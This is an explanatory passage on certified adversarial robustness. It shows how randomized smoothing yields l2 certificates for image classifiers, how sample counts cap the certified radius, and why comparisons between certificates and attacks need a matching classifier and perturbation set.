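The same order holds for accuracy at a given budget. Certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under attack. If a classifier has 40% certified accuracy and keeps 55% under the best known attack, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. This range can only narrow, either because more queries lower the upper bound or because a better proof raises the lower bound.

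Randomized smoothing is a common way to get l2 certificates for large networks. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most frequent label. If the label "race car" has a probability p above one half under this noise, no perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the output. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16.

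A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may cross into regions with another label. In the proof, the worst case for a given p is a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with "race car" on one side and the other labels beyond it. The image is then σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. The share of "race car" falls to one half only when the image reaches the boundary, so any shorter shift leaves "race car" in the majority.

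In practice p is unknown, so the method must estimate a lower limit for it from a sample, which caps the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "race car", one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With only 200 copies, the cap is about 1.83σ. Even with 100,000 copies, certifying the benchmark budget of 3.0 requires noise with σ of at least 0.79, or about 200 grey levels per value. A network that recognises a race car through that much noise is hard to train and usually loses accuracy on clear photographs.

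The network has to be trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for an earlier method, whose certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 0.5 was 69.8% with noise in training and 10.2% without. An l1 radius is not comparable with an l2 radius.

The new method in that work replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It certifies images almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Because the network is not linear, the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the method accounts for the approximation error.

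Comparing attacks with certificates makes sense only if both concern the same classifier and the same set of perturbations. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the underlying network predicts most often across many noisy copies of the input. An attack that fools the underlying network at a distance smaller than the certified radius therefore doesn't contradict the certificate.

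*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to network traffic instead of images, illustrates the difficulty. It found accuracy under attack up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy, and attributes the gap to a cautious estimate from only 200 samples. But the attacks came from a different model, so they may have been weak. They also had an l∞ budget, while the certificates were for l2, and the two accuracies were measured on different sets of samples. The paper describes the comparison as a consistency check rather than a proof.

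Certificates also apply more directly to targeted attacks than the robustness rankings do. If no perturbation smaller than 1.16 changes the label, none can change it to "tiger". An untargeted attack that succeeds at 1.4 doesn't show that a perturbation of that size could change the label to "tiger", because the boundary for that class may be much farther away. An attacker could therefore probably reach a chosen class at a norm of 3.0 on a smaller share of images than the accuracies in the table suggest, but neither AttackBench nor the newer ensembles measure that share.
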